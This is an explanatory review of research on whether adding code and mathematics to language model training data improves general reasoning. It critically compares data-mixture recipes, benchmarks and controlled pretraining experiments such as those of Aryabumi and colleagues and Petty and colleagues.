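# Mixing mathematics and code into language model training data: the evidence on reasoning and the trade-offs

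## What is mixed into the training data and how its effect is measured

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (roughly a short word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage. Developers decide what kinds of text the model learns from and in what proportions. This combination is called the data mixture, and the fraction of training tokens that comes from one kind of text is its mixture share. Web pages usually make up most of the mixture, but almost every general-purpose model also learns from program code and mathematical writing. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical share of code at 10 to 30%.

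Including code in the training data helps a model to program. Many developers also believe, largely from comparing finished models, that code and mathematics improve reasoning on tasks that involve neither, such as a question about a contract or a household accident. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) tested this for code in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They described the existing evidence as anecdotal because no earlier work had properly controlled the amounts of code and ordinary language used to train each model.

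### The stages of training

Pretraining begins with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, are random. The network reads a stretch of text and predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability: 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gave one tenth. Averaged over a mixture, the penalty is a weighted sum,

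L = w(web) × L(web) + w(code) × L(code) + w(math) × L(math) + …

where the weights w are the mixture shares and add up to one. A larger share for code therefore gives code more pull on the parameters. Since one set of parameters serves every kind of text, an adjustment that improves predictions about code also shifts predictions about prose, for better or worse.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of training a modern model family, which makes it a convenient example. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, and then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents. The later stages were supervised fine-tuning on example questions with the desired answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning,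 in which the model is rewarded when its attempts succeed. Other research groups often take a pretrained model and keep training it to predict tokens of new material, such as a mathematical corpus. This is usually called continued pretraining, though the distinction from mid-training is loose. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, defines mid-training as continued pretraining aimed at particular capabilities.

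The mixture changes from stage to stage. Grouped by kind of text and rounded, the Olmo 3 figures are:

| Kind of text | Pretraining tokens (share) | Mid-training tokens (share) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion (76.1%) | 27.4 billion (27.4%) |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion (13.6%) | 5.0 billion (5.0%) |
| Code | 409 billion (6.9%) | 20.0 billion (20.0%) |
| Mathematics | 203 billion (3.4%) | 19.2 billion (19.2%) |
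| Encyclopedic text | 2.5 billion (0.04%) | none listed separately |
| Question-answer pairs, instructions, written-out reasoning | none | 28.3 billion (28.3%) |

The share of code nearly triples in mid-training, but the model is trained on only about a twentieth as many code tokens as in pretraining because mid-training uses far fewer tokens overall. Comparing the amount of code in each stage therefore requires the total token count as well as the share.

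Other recipes differ widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a pretraining run of 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35.5% were code, 35.0% English web text and 23.9% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Late training stages tend to use less web text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists one model whose share of web text fell from 75% to 58% by its last stage, while code rose from 20% to 24% and mathematics from 5% to 14%. ZGCM-1 keeps code and mathematics near 20% each throughout mid-training. The share of code does not always rise as web text falls. Across the four stages in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), web text falls from 70% to about 10%, while code rises from 8.6% to 18.8% and then drops to 7.7%.

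Good technical text is scarce, so giving it a high share of the training data often means repeating it. Reflection trained on 3.6 trillion distinct tokens of code an average of 2.3 times each, compared with 1.5 times for English web text. Olmo 3 drew its code from a pool of 137 billion tokens and trained on that pool about three times. An experiment that raises the share of code may add new programs, more passes over the same programs, or both.

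### The ingredients

Web text consists of crawled pages that have been cleaned, and the cleaning partly determines how much technical material remains. Reflection tested a standard set of web filters on the code, mathematics and science pages it had chosen to keep, and found that the filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group. Two corpora labelled as web text can therefore contain very different amounts of mathematics before anyone adds more.

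Code is harder to define. Zhao and colleagues separate pure code, meaning standalone programs stripped of comments and explanation, from code-text data, which alternates code and prose, as in notebooks, question-and-answer pages and worked calculations in finance or physics. Few others separate the two so strictly. Petty and colleagues used files from public GitHub repositories with the comments left in, and they suspect that pairing code with a plain description of what it does may matter for tasks outside programming. Reflection counts source files, notebooks and web pages about code all as code. Two studies of "25% code" may therefore use different kinds of data, and only a study that separates code from the explanations around it can show whether an effect comes from the explanations.

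Mathematical text covers research papers, textbooks, lesson pages, forum answers and problem sets. Ettinger and colleagues include papers from arXiv, the main repository of research preprints, because these keep formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. Problem sets are increasingly generated by machine. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early collection that combined over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy with about 5 million script-generated ones. For Olmo 3, a language model wrote 100 new problems in the style of each of 7,500 existing competition problems, and the developers added solutions as programs and conversations.

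### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Adding data from a domain mostly improves a model's performance in that domain. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a model of 0.1 billion parameters on their mathematics exercises, and it then solved 5.4% of a set of competition problems, about the same as a model 130 times larger that had not seen the exercises (5.6%). This large gain was measured only on mathematics problems, so it is not evidence of better reasoning in other domains.

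Mathematics and code both use symbols, variables and procedures that must run in the right order, so training on mathematical text could plausibly help a model write programs, or training on code help it do arithmetic. Transfer between the two may be enough for developers who want a model for technical work.

Only better performance on general tasks, such as answering questions about law, history, everyday events or the meaning of a sentence, would support the broad claim that training on mathematics and code improves reasoning. This improvement is hard to isolate because general test suites contain technical questions. MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, includes mathematics, physics and computer science among its subjects. BIG-Bench, another broad collection, includes multiplying five-digit numbers. Petty and colleagues left out the BIG-Bench tasks that test code directly but kept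 the arithmetic, and they report results for each task as well as in aggregate. When a study gives only an average, higher scores on technical questions can be mistaken for better general reasoning and can hide lower scores on everything else.

### Replacing text or adding to it

Suppose a developer has a budget of 1 trillion training tokens and wants 25% of them to be code. In a fixed-budget design, the total stays at 1 trillion, so 250 billion tokens of code replace 250 billion tokens of other text. Models trained with and without the added code use the same amount of compute, and comparing them shows whether the code helps the model more than the text it replaces.

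In an additive design the ordinary text stays at 1 trillion tokens and the code goes on top. Petty and colleagues give the formula, with m for the share of code:

N(total) = N(language) / (1 − m)

For m = 0.25, the total is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33 trillion tokens, of which 333 billion are code. (Adding only 250 billion would make the share 20%.) This design removes no ordinary text, but the model trains for a third longer, which tends to help by itself. To control for this, Petty and colleagues also trained models on language alone, each on as many tokens as one of the models with added code. They ran both designs with a base of 132 billion tokens of language, using code shares of up to 90% in the fixed-budget runs and up to 50% in the additive ones. They trained each combination from five random starting points to distinguish effects from chance.

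When the training budget is fixed, the measured effect of removing one kind of data depends on what replaces it. Zhao and colleagues remove one kind and increase all the others in proportion. If a mixture is 20% code, 10% mathematics and 70% everything else, removing the code raises mathematics to 12.5%, a quarter more mathematical text than before. If the code-free model then does better at mathematics, the comparison alone cannot show whether the code was harmful or the extra mathematics was useful.

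### Benchmarks and scores

Ten benchmarks, or standard test sets, recur in this research. All are public, so a model can also score high because its training data included test questions.

- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic: someone bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so how many does each get? Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, expected a bright middle school student to manage every one.
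- MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and ignores the working.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Hendrycks and colleagues place its problems at the top level of MATH.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, found that people without special training got 34.5% right, and estimated about 90% for experts.
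- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to defeat a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field reached 65%, and skilled outsiders with web access and over half an hour per question reached 34%. Many studies use only the 198 hardest, the Diamond subset.
- HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. The model picks the likeliest of four continuations of an ordinary scene, three of them machine-written. People score above 95%, as Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, report.
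- PIQA covers physical common sense, with a choice between two ways of achieving a household goal.
- BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 very mixed tasks, from how many legs a horse has to whether an evasive reply means yes or no.
- HumanEval consists of short Python functions for the model to write from a description. Automatic tests check whether they work.
- LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests, and is much harder.

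Several of these tests once seemed nearly impossible for language models. The best score on MATH in the 2021 paper was 6.9%; by late 2025, Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scored 96.2%. Such tests are now of little use for assessing the strongest models, but they still separate the small models that researchers train to compare mixtures.

Studies report changes in scores either in percentage points or as relative gains. A rise from 40% to 44% correct is a gain of 4 points, or 10% in relative terms, while a rise from 4% to 8% is also 4 points but a relative gain of 100%. The choice of measure matters most when scores are low. The 2021 MATH paper, for example, reports a 1.5-point difference between two sizes of model, from 5.4% to 6.9%, as "+28%". On multiple-choice tests, small models often score about the same as guessing, which gives 25% with four options and 50% with two. To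 detect progress at this level, Ettinger and colleagues' smaller experiments measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer, scaled by the answer's length, which can improve well before the model starts choosing correctly.

Studies also use the word "reasoning" to mean different things. Zhao and colleagues' "comprehensive reasoning" category contains only PIQA and HellaSwag, which the 2020 MMLU paper describes as tests of abilities that almost every child has. In *Olmo 3*, the heading covers logic puzzles and exam questions. Elsewhere it means olympiad mathematics. Much of this variation comes from the cost of training. Researchers who want to train many models on different mixtures have to keep them small, and small models fail at hard problems whatever data they are trained on. On the 2025 AIME, two of Zhao and colleagues' models trained on the full mixture scored 0.4% and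 2.9%. The experiments that control the data most tightly therefore rely on short multiple-choice questions, while the olympiad results come mostly from larger models whose training differed in many other ways. One study can find that code harms reasoning and another that it helps, and both can be right because they measure different abilities.

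## Comparisons of finished models and the recipes developers use

Much of the research on code and reasoning cites a blog post that Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The post also circulates as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023). They tried to work out from public information how OpenAI had developed ChatGPT from GPT-3, its large model of 2020. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but could not do chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. That ability appeared in two models from the later GPT-3.5 series, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002.

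Fu and colleagues saw two main changes between the older and newer models. OpenAI had added code to the training data and introduced instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning on requests and suitable responses. An intermediate model, text-davinci-001, had instruction tuning but presumably no code training, and it was poor at chain-of-thought reasoning, which left code as the "number one suspect". Other models fitted the pattern. Google's PaLM could reason in steps, and its training data included code, though they give the share as 5% in one place and 8% in another. A 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model built mainly for programming also did well on reasoning in ordinary language. Fu and colleagues also thought it intuitive that writing a procedure resembles solving a problem step by step.

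This argument works only if nothing else important changed between the models, and Fu and colleagues gave reasons to think that a lot had. The training data of code-davinci-002 ran to 2021, while GPT-3's web text ended in 2019, and the newer model could take in 8,192 tokens at once instead of 2,048. They also thought it highly likely that OpenAI had started from a different base model, trained in unknown ways and possibly much larger. The case against instruction tuning was also weak. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* first said that text-davinci-001 could not do chain-of-thought reasoning at all. After Denny Zhou of Google objected, Fu and colleagues corrected this to say that it could, but much less well. If a model without code training could already reason a little in steps, code training was not required for that ability.

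The post describes all of this as correlation and says that no hard evidence identified code as the cause. Its closing summary still lists complex reasoning as a likely result of code training. Later readers were less cautious. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), who set out to test the idea in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, cited the post among work that had "verified" the strong reasoning of code-trained models.

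### CodePanGu and its text-only relatives

Ma and colleagues trained CodePanGu, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 gigabytes of text and about 50 gigabytes of Python programs. They compared it with the 2.6- and 13-billion-parameter versions of PanGu, a family of Chinese language models that another team had trained only on text, from similar sources. Scores are percentages correct, except in the last row, which shows word overlap with a reference program.

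| Task | PanGu 2.6B (text) | PanGu 13B (text) | CodePanGu 2.6B (text and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial examination | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Judging whether code answers a question | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing Python | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

CodePanGu beat the text model of its own size, the smaller PanGu, on all six tasks, and Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning. But the gains outside programming are small, with a difference of about a tenth of a point on science questions. Every logic score is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests the test had only 22 questions, so CodePanGu probably got one more right than the smaller PanGu and one fewer than the larger. The larger PanGu has five times the parameters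 of the smaller one but did no better on law and slightly worse on science, so the tests also distinguish poorly between models of this size.

In a further experiment, both 2.6B models received written-out reasoning along with the question. CodePanGu scored 70.3% on science against 68.8% for PanGu, and 72.8% on analogies against 69.6%. Because the reasoning was supplied, this does not test the ability to produce reasoning steps, which Fu and colleagues had traced to code.

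CodePanGu also did worse than the text model on some tasks. In a reading test that requires extracting the answer from a passage, its score for overlap with the correct answer was 8.7, against 15.3 for the text model. It also scored between one and two points lower on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. With code added only during instruction tuning, the smaller PanGu improved on logic, law and programming but got worse at science and analogies.

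Petty and colleagues objected that the comparison does not isolate the effect of code. CodePanGu trained on about 42 billion tokens, nearly 60% more than the 26.5 billion or so used for the PanGu models. The models also differed in their number of attention heads (parts of the network that relate tokens to one another) and in the settings of the training algorithm. Ma and colleagues also used a different tokenizer for CodePanGu, with a vocabulary of 130,044 tokens instead of 40,000, which makes even the token counts hard to compare. This additive design lacked a necessary control, a text-only model trained for equally long. The extra training could explain the small gains in general reasoning, and the new tokenizer could have contributed to gains or losses.

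### Boxes and slot machines

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, followed up a similar contrast between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 using models whose training is better documented. They compared Llama 2 with Code Llama, DeepSeek with DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma with CodeGemma. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first, a general model, further on code. They tested entity tracking, which means following how things change over the course of a text. The model reads what each of seven boxes contains, then reads up to twelve changes, such as a map moving from one box to another or someone removing a bill, and has to give the final contents.

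The code-trained Llama models with 13 and 70 billion parameters consistently beat their base models on questions about boxes whose contents had changed, and so did DeepSeek-Coder. The smallest Code Llama and CodeGemma gained little, and on the harder cases they did no better than guessing at random among the objects mentioned with the box. Kim and colleagues suspect that model size and the amount of code both matter, since DeepSeek-Coder had 2 trillion tokens of further training and Code Llama had 500 billion.

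Further training on mathematics helped much less. At 34 billion parameters, Llemma, which is Code Llama trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9% on the changed boxes, against 45.5% for Code Llama. A Mistral model fine-tuned on solutions to mathematics problems mostly did worse than the original. Kim and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from these results. The Mistral model's mathematics data was tiny compared with Code Llama's code data, and the models trained on ordinary mathematical text had all trained on code first, so they may have had less room to improve.

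The result for code has a similar weakness to the PanGu comparison, because nobody gave Llama 2 another 500 billion tokens of prose to see whether that would help as much. Petty and colleagues also note that such pairs only compare models with and without extra code, so they don't show the effect of different amounts. The pattern is still suggestive, because the gains are large in several models and the task is in ordinary English. But the task is also unusually close to programming. Tracking the contents of a box is a lot like tracking the value of a variable, which is the explanation Kim and colleagues favor.

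In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks further from programming and found no benefit from training on code. They put 35 language models through seven experiments from cognitive psychology, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts or deciding when to stop inflating a balloon that may burst. They then used regression to estimate how different features of the models affected the results. Larger models scored higher on average and planned more, meaning they used the structure of the task instead of just repeating choices that had been rewarded. Training on code had no significant effect on scores or planning.

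This result is weak evidence against code in pretraining because of how Coda-Forno and colleagues classified the models. They counted a model as a code model only if it had been fine-tuned on code, so only three of the 35 models qualified, all versions of Code Llama. They listed text-davinci-002 as a model without code, although Fu and colleagues had used it to argue that code produces reasoning. With three code models from one family, the regression could easily have missed a modest benefit.

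Both studies tested Code Llama with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the choice of models alone cannot explain their opposite conclusions. One plausible explanation is that further training on code helps a model keep track of changing states but does little for decisions under uncertainty, though neither study tested this directly.

### What developers put in, and why

Developers raised the share of code while researchers were still arguing about its effects. Code made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's original LLaMA in 2023 and 17% for Llama 3. Many general models now use 10 to 30% code, the range that Zhao and colleagues give, although Olmo 3 used less in pretraining and Reflection's Beam used more.

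The share of a training mixture given to one kind of data is only a rough guide to how useful the developer thinks that data is, because the share also depends on how much is available. When Ettinger and colleagues chose the pretraining mixture for Olmo 3, they avoided repeating any kind of data more than about four to seven times. They had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and trained on 152 billion, or about four and a half passes, which left limited room for more. They also held back small but valuable collections for mid-training, where a few billion tokens can make a difference. The much larger share of mathematics in Olmo 3's mid-training data than in its pretraining data therefore partly reflects what was available.

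Developers mostly say they include mathematics and code to improve models at mathematics and programming themselves. For mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues prioritized large gains in those two areas and sought smaller gains in general knowledge, instruction following and reasoning. They tried 25 mathematical sources in 80 short training runs, and the gains they report for the sources they kept are on MATH and GSM8K. One set of rewritten mathematical web pages raised the model's MATH score by 18.5 points and its GSM8K score by 27.4. Those gains are a good reason to include the pages in a model meant to do mathematics, whatever their effect on its other abilities.

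According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA gave similar weights to data sources of similar estimated quality. It used a varied mixture in the first phase of pretraining and mainly high-quality data in the second. NVIDIA used the same two-phase plan for the largest model in the family, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Web text made up about 49% of that model's first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The rest was code, mathematics, academic papers, Wikipedia, legal texts, text in eleven languages other than English, and synthetic examples in the style of fine-tuning data.

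Two other decisions in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* are relevant to transfer. To improve legal reasoning, the developers added legal datasets rather than relying on code and mathematics. This raised the average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. When choosing a version of the model at the end of pretraining, they looked for a "balanced trade-off between knowledge, math, and code", which implies that these abilities did not always improve together.

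Widespread use shows that developers find code and mathematics worth the training tokens. But demand for coding assistants could justify much of that by itself, and a developer who expected no transfer to other tasks might choose the same mixture. The recipes also aren't independent. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reuses the Nano model's mixture, and the Ultra mixture adapts both. Olmo 3 uses largely the same types of sources as other open models. Similar mixtures from a dozen developers may therefore reflect a few early decisions that the rest found no reason to change.

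Outsiders can check very little of this. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, observe that most open releases provide the model's parameters but little information about the data beyond a total token count. Their own report on the model, Soofi S, lists the tokens, repetitions and share of every source, including sources they considered and left out. Proprietary models are even harder to check. Coda-Forno and colleagues included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and relied on their best available knowledge because details of some models were difficult or impossible to get.

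Full disclosure would not settle the causal question either. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares NVIDIA's model with four other large base models. NVIDIA's model has by far the highest score on MATH (82.0, with the next at 68.4) and the highest on HumanEval, but the lowest on PIQA and on WinoGrande, a common-sense test of what a word such as "it" refers to. This does not show that technical data weakens common sense, because the five models differ in size, design and length of training as well as in data. To measure the effect of their data, Droste and colleagues gave Soofi S the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Nano, which removed one of these differences. But they had deliberately increased the amount of German, and a gap between the two models could come from that as easily as from the code.

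## Pretraining experiments that vary the share of code

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with finished models by training a set of models from scratch and changing only the mixture. This takes a lot of computation because each mixture needs its own pretraining run. For *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues pretrained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, each with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Training on 200 billion tokens took 4,736 chip-hours for a smaller model and 13,824 for a larger one.

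The researchers took their text from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, research papers and encyclopedia articles. They removed everything from GitHub and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which left 503 billion tokens. They kept the research papers, so even a model trained without code had some mathematics in its training data. Most of the code came from public GitHub repositories in 25 programming languages.

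The reasoning score is the average over eleven tests in ordinary language, including HellaSwag, PIQA, yes-or-no questions about a passage, easy school science, and choosing the sensible ending of a short story. None of them tests mathematics, so a higher average cannot come from better arithmetic. Two sets of factual questions that the model must answer from memory measured world knowledge. HumanEval and a similar set of short Python tasks measured programming.

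### From no code to all code

In their basic experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six 470-million-parameter models on a fixed budget of 200 billion tokens each. Code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the tokens, and text made up the rest. The table gives relative changes from the model trained without code.

| Share of code | Language reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
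| 75% | roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Programming scores were zero without code and rose steadily with its share. The model trained only on code scored 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code. World knowledge fell slowly at first and then steeply, as expected when code replaces text that contains facts. Reasoning was best at 25% code, held up until about 75%, and then dropped sharply.

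The often-repeated figure of 25% code comes from this experiment. Aryabumi and colleagues recommend that share because it gave the best average of reasoning and knowledge scores, although knowledge scores alone were best with no code. A developer who cares more about facts than about HellaSwag would therefore choose a lower share. The nearest other shares tested were 0 and 50%, so the true peak could be well above or below 25%.

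The gain is also small. Another text-only model in the study, trained for twice as long, averaged 49.0% on the reasoning tests, and a 3.4% relative gain on that score would be about 1.7 points. Aryabumi and colleagues trained only one model at each share of code, so the experiment doesn't measure how much scores vary between runs on the same mixture. The losses of knowledge at high shares of code are too large for such variation to explain, but it could affect the exact size and position of the reasoning peak.

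The size of the drop in reasoning at 100% code is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, a model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and markup scored 44.7%, only 9% lower in relative terms than the text-only model's 49.0%, even though the text-only model had trained on twice as many tokens. The markup may partly explain why this drop was smaller. It made up a fifth of that model's data, and more than half of the markup files were Markdown documents, which usually contain a lot of prose.

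### Code first, text later

Aryabumi and colleagues got larger gains by changing the order of the data. They compared four recipes, each with 400 billion tokens of pretraining. One used only text, and another used half code throughout. In the other two, the first 200 billion tokens were half code in one and all code in the other, and the remaining 200 billion were 90% text and 10% code in both.

Each recipe ended with a cooldown of 40 billion tokens. During a cooldown, the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, falls towards zero. The data selected for this stage was high-quality text, mathematics, instruction-style examples and 20% code. Each cell below gives the score before and after the cooldown.

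| Recipe | Text / code tokens before cooldown | Reasoning | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 billion / 0 | 49.0 → 54.1 | 9.5 → 11.1 | 0.4 → 4.4 |
| Half code throughout | 200 billion / 200 billion | 51.8 → 53.2 | 8.1 → 11.1 | 9.0 → 8.4 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 280 billion / 120 billion | 53.0 → 54.9 | 9.9 → 10.9 | 4.8 → 5.8 |
| All code, then mostly text | 180 billion / 220 billion | 53.3 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 4.1 → 7.5 |

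The abstract reports that code improves reasoning by 8.2%, world knowledge by 4.2% and programming twelvefold. These figures are correct as relative gains of the third recipe over the first before the cooldown. The third recipe scored 53.0 on reasoning against 49.0 for the first, 9.9 against 9.5 on world knowledge, and 4.8 against 0.4 on programming, but the absolute gains in knowledge and programming are 0.4 and 4.4 points.

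The pre-cooldown scores are still the best evidence in the study that code can help with tasks unrelated to programming. The model that started with only code had trained on 180 billion tokens of text, less than half as many as the text-only model, yet it matched that model on knowledge and beat it by 4.3 points on reasoning. The model may have learned something from code that carries over to ordinary language, as Aryabumi and colleagues conclude. Alternatively, a model this small may gain so little from its last 200 billion tokens of web text that other useful material would have helped as much. Testing this second explanation would require a run that replaced the code with some other new material, which the study does not include.

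After the cooldown, most of the advantage disappears. The text-only recipe gains 5.1 points on reasoning and ends at 54.1, 0.8 behind the best recipe. It is slightly ahead of that recipe on knowledge, 11.1 against 10.9. The recipe that began with pure code went from the highest reasoning score before the cooldown to the lowest after it. Each recipe was run only once, so the 0.8-point gap between the top two is too small to rank them.

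The text-only model was trained on code only in the cooldown, which included 8 billion tokens of it, less than 2% of the 440 billion total. If that code caused the model's improvement, a small amount at the end helps on these reasoning tests nearly as much as 120 billion tokens earlier on. If the mathematics, the instruction-style examples or the better text caused it, early code was a substitute for something the cooldown supplies anyway. Either way, a developer who plans a cooldown of this kind has little reason to add code to early pretraining to improve general reasoning. Early code still helps with programming, where the model trained on half code throughout scores 8.4 after the cooldown, against 4.4 for the model given code only at the end.

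Aryabumi and colleagues tested a cooldown without code, which would help to decide between the two explanations, but only on the third recipe. It produced no gain in reasoning, while the cooldown with code raised reasoning by 3.6% and knowledge by 10.1%. This suggests that the code in the cooldown matters. But the model in that test had already trained on 120 billion tokens of code, so it may have had less to gain from the cooldown's other ingredients than a text-only model would. A code-free cooldown on a text-only model would be more informative, but the final comparison does not include one, so every model in it had trained on some code.

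Aryabumi and colleagues also had a larger language model judge pairs of answers to 200 open-ended prompts. Before the cooldown, the models that began with code won 53.3% of comparisons against the text-only model. The standard error of a win rate over 200 prompts is about 3.5 points, so equally good models could produce this result by chance. After the cooldown, the third recipe led the text-only model by three or four points, or six to eight prompts, while the model with half code throughout lost to the text-only model by three points.

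### Better code and larger models

The type of code made a difference as well. Starting from models trained only on GitHub code, Aryabumi and colleagues replaced some of it with other material and kept the total at 200 billion tokens:

- Replacing 20% with markup such as Markdown and HTML raised reasoning by 2.8% and lowered programming by 15.7%.
- Replacing 15% with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks raised reasoning by 6.3% and lowered programming by 9.4%.
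- Replacing 10% with synthetic Python problems, which had passed formal verification, raised reasoning by 9% and programming by 44.9%.

The synthetic set is private and contains only 3.2 billion tokens, so at a 10% share the model trained on it about six times. Repeated data usually adds less than new data, which makes the result more striking. These percentages overstate what a normal model would gain, because the comparison model had trained on almost no prose. Some of the improvement in reasoning may also come from plain English, which discussion threads and programming problems usually contain more of than source files do. When Aryabumi and colleagues added the synthetic problems to the early phase of the third recipe, reasoning improved by only about 2%, while programming still improved by at least 35%.

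Aryabumi and colleagues repeated the main recipes with 2.8 billion parameters and the same number of tokens. The recipes that ended in mostly text again did 6 to 7% better on language tasks than the one with half code throughout, and more than 40% worse at programming. They take this as a sign that their findings hold at larger sizes. But the gains they report at this size are relative to the half-code model, so they show the benefit of finishing on text, not of including code. They ran the sweep behind the 25% figure only at the smaller size.

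### Adding code without removing text

All of these runs kept the total token count fixed. Petty and colleagues also ran the additive design, with its language-only controls, on models with 374 million parameters. They trained each mixture five times, so their results depend much less on random variation between runs.

Petty and colleagues were mainly interested in compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who has seen the word "hedgehog" only as the object of a sentence can easily understand it as the subject. They expected code to help because programs constantly recombine a small set of names and functions. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks, then tested it on combinations missing from the fine-tuning examples.

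In two of the tasks, COGS and its simplified variant COGS-vf, the model must translate an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", the COGS-vf answer is an "eat" expression with the hedgehog as agent and the cake as theme, with the bed nested inside the cake's entry. The easier test items use a known word in a new grammatical role. The harder, structural items use a known construction in a new place. For instance, "on the mat" might modify the subject when such phrases modified only objects in the examples.

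Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of code share. On the structural items of COGS-vf, the slope was 0.147 in the fixed-budget design and 0.165 in the additive one. A slope of 0.147 means that accuracy would rise by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code. The fixed-budget mixtures stopped at 90% code, and over that range the fitted line rises from about 19% to 32% correct.

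The additive result is more convincing because its control shows that adding code helped with the structural items, while adding the same amount of text did not. According to the fitted lines, a model trained on 132 billion tokens of text and 132 billion of code gets about 24% of these items right, compared with about 15% for a model trained on 264 billion tokens of text.

On the easier COGS-vf items, accuracy rose with added code at a slope of 0.025, but it rose at 0.024 in the language-only control models, where Petty and colleagues added text instead. The apparent gain was therefore not specific to code. On the structural items of the original COGS, accuracy stayed near zero whatever the mixture.

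Petty and colleagues tested whether code merely teaches a model to write tidy formulas, since both programs and logical formulas need matching parentheses. They counted the answers with balanced parentheses and found that code generally made no difference to that count, or reduced it slightly. They conclude that the models trained on code had become better at working out who did what to whom. This is some evidence that the improvement was not only in formatting, though the task's answers look a lot like code.

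Arithmetic also improved. On multiple-choice problems in the fixed-budget design, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code and then declined, and this pattern was stronger for longer numbers. In the additive design, the slope rose from 0.172 for one-digit problems to 0.397 for five-digit ones. Petty and colleagues list no language-only slopes for these problems, so longer training could explain part of the additive gain. Slopes in the fixed-budget design were smaller but still positive, between 0.062 and 0.135, and longer training cannot explain that gain.

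### What code cost in language and knowledge

In the third fine-tuning task, the model turns an active English sentence into a passive one, so that "our vultures admired her walrus" becomes "her walrus was admired by our vultures". Accuracy fell steeply as the share of code rose, with a slope of −0.416 in the fixed-budget design and −0.263 in the additive one. If code taught a general skill of recombining parts, it should have helped here as it did with the formulas.

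Accuracy also fell when Petty and colleagues added more text instead of code, with a slope of −0.193, so some of the drop in the additive setting is not due to code. But by the fitted lines, the model with equal amounts of text and code still gets only about 64% of the new sentences right, compared with about 82% for the language-only model trained for equally long. The benefit for compositional generalization therefore depends on the form of the answer, which is a serious problem for the idea that code improves abstract reasoning in general.

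Four BIG-Bench tasks that Petty and colleagues single out as harmed by code show losses of different sizes. The slopes are:

| Task | Fixed budget | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the meaning of a word part that several words share | −0.093 | −0.049 |
| General knowledge | −0.084 | −0.097 |
| Reasoning about fantasy situations | −0.047 | −0.062 |
| Deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no | −0.013 | +0.006 |

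The result for indirect replies should not count as a loss. Petty and colleagues describe all four tasks as worse in both designs, but the slope for indirect replies is close to zero and changes sign. The models scored about 52% on these two-option questions, so they could barely do the task with any mixture.

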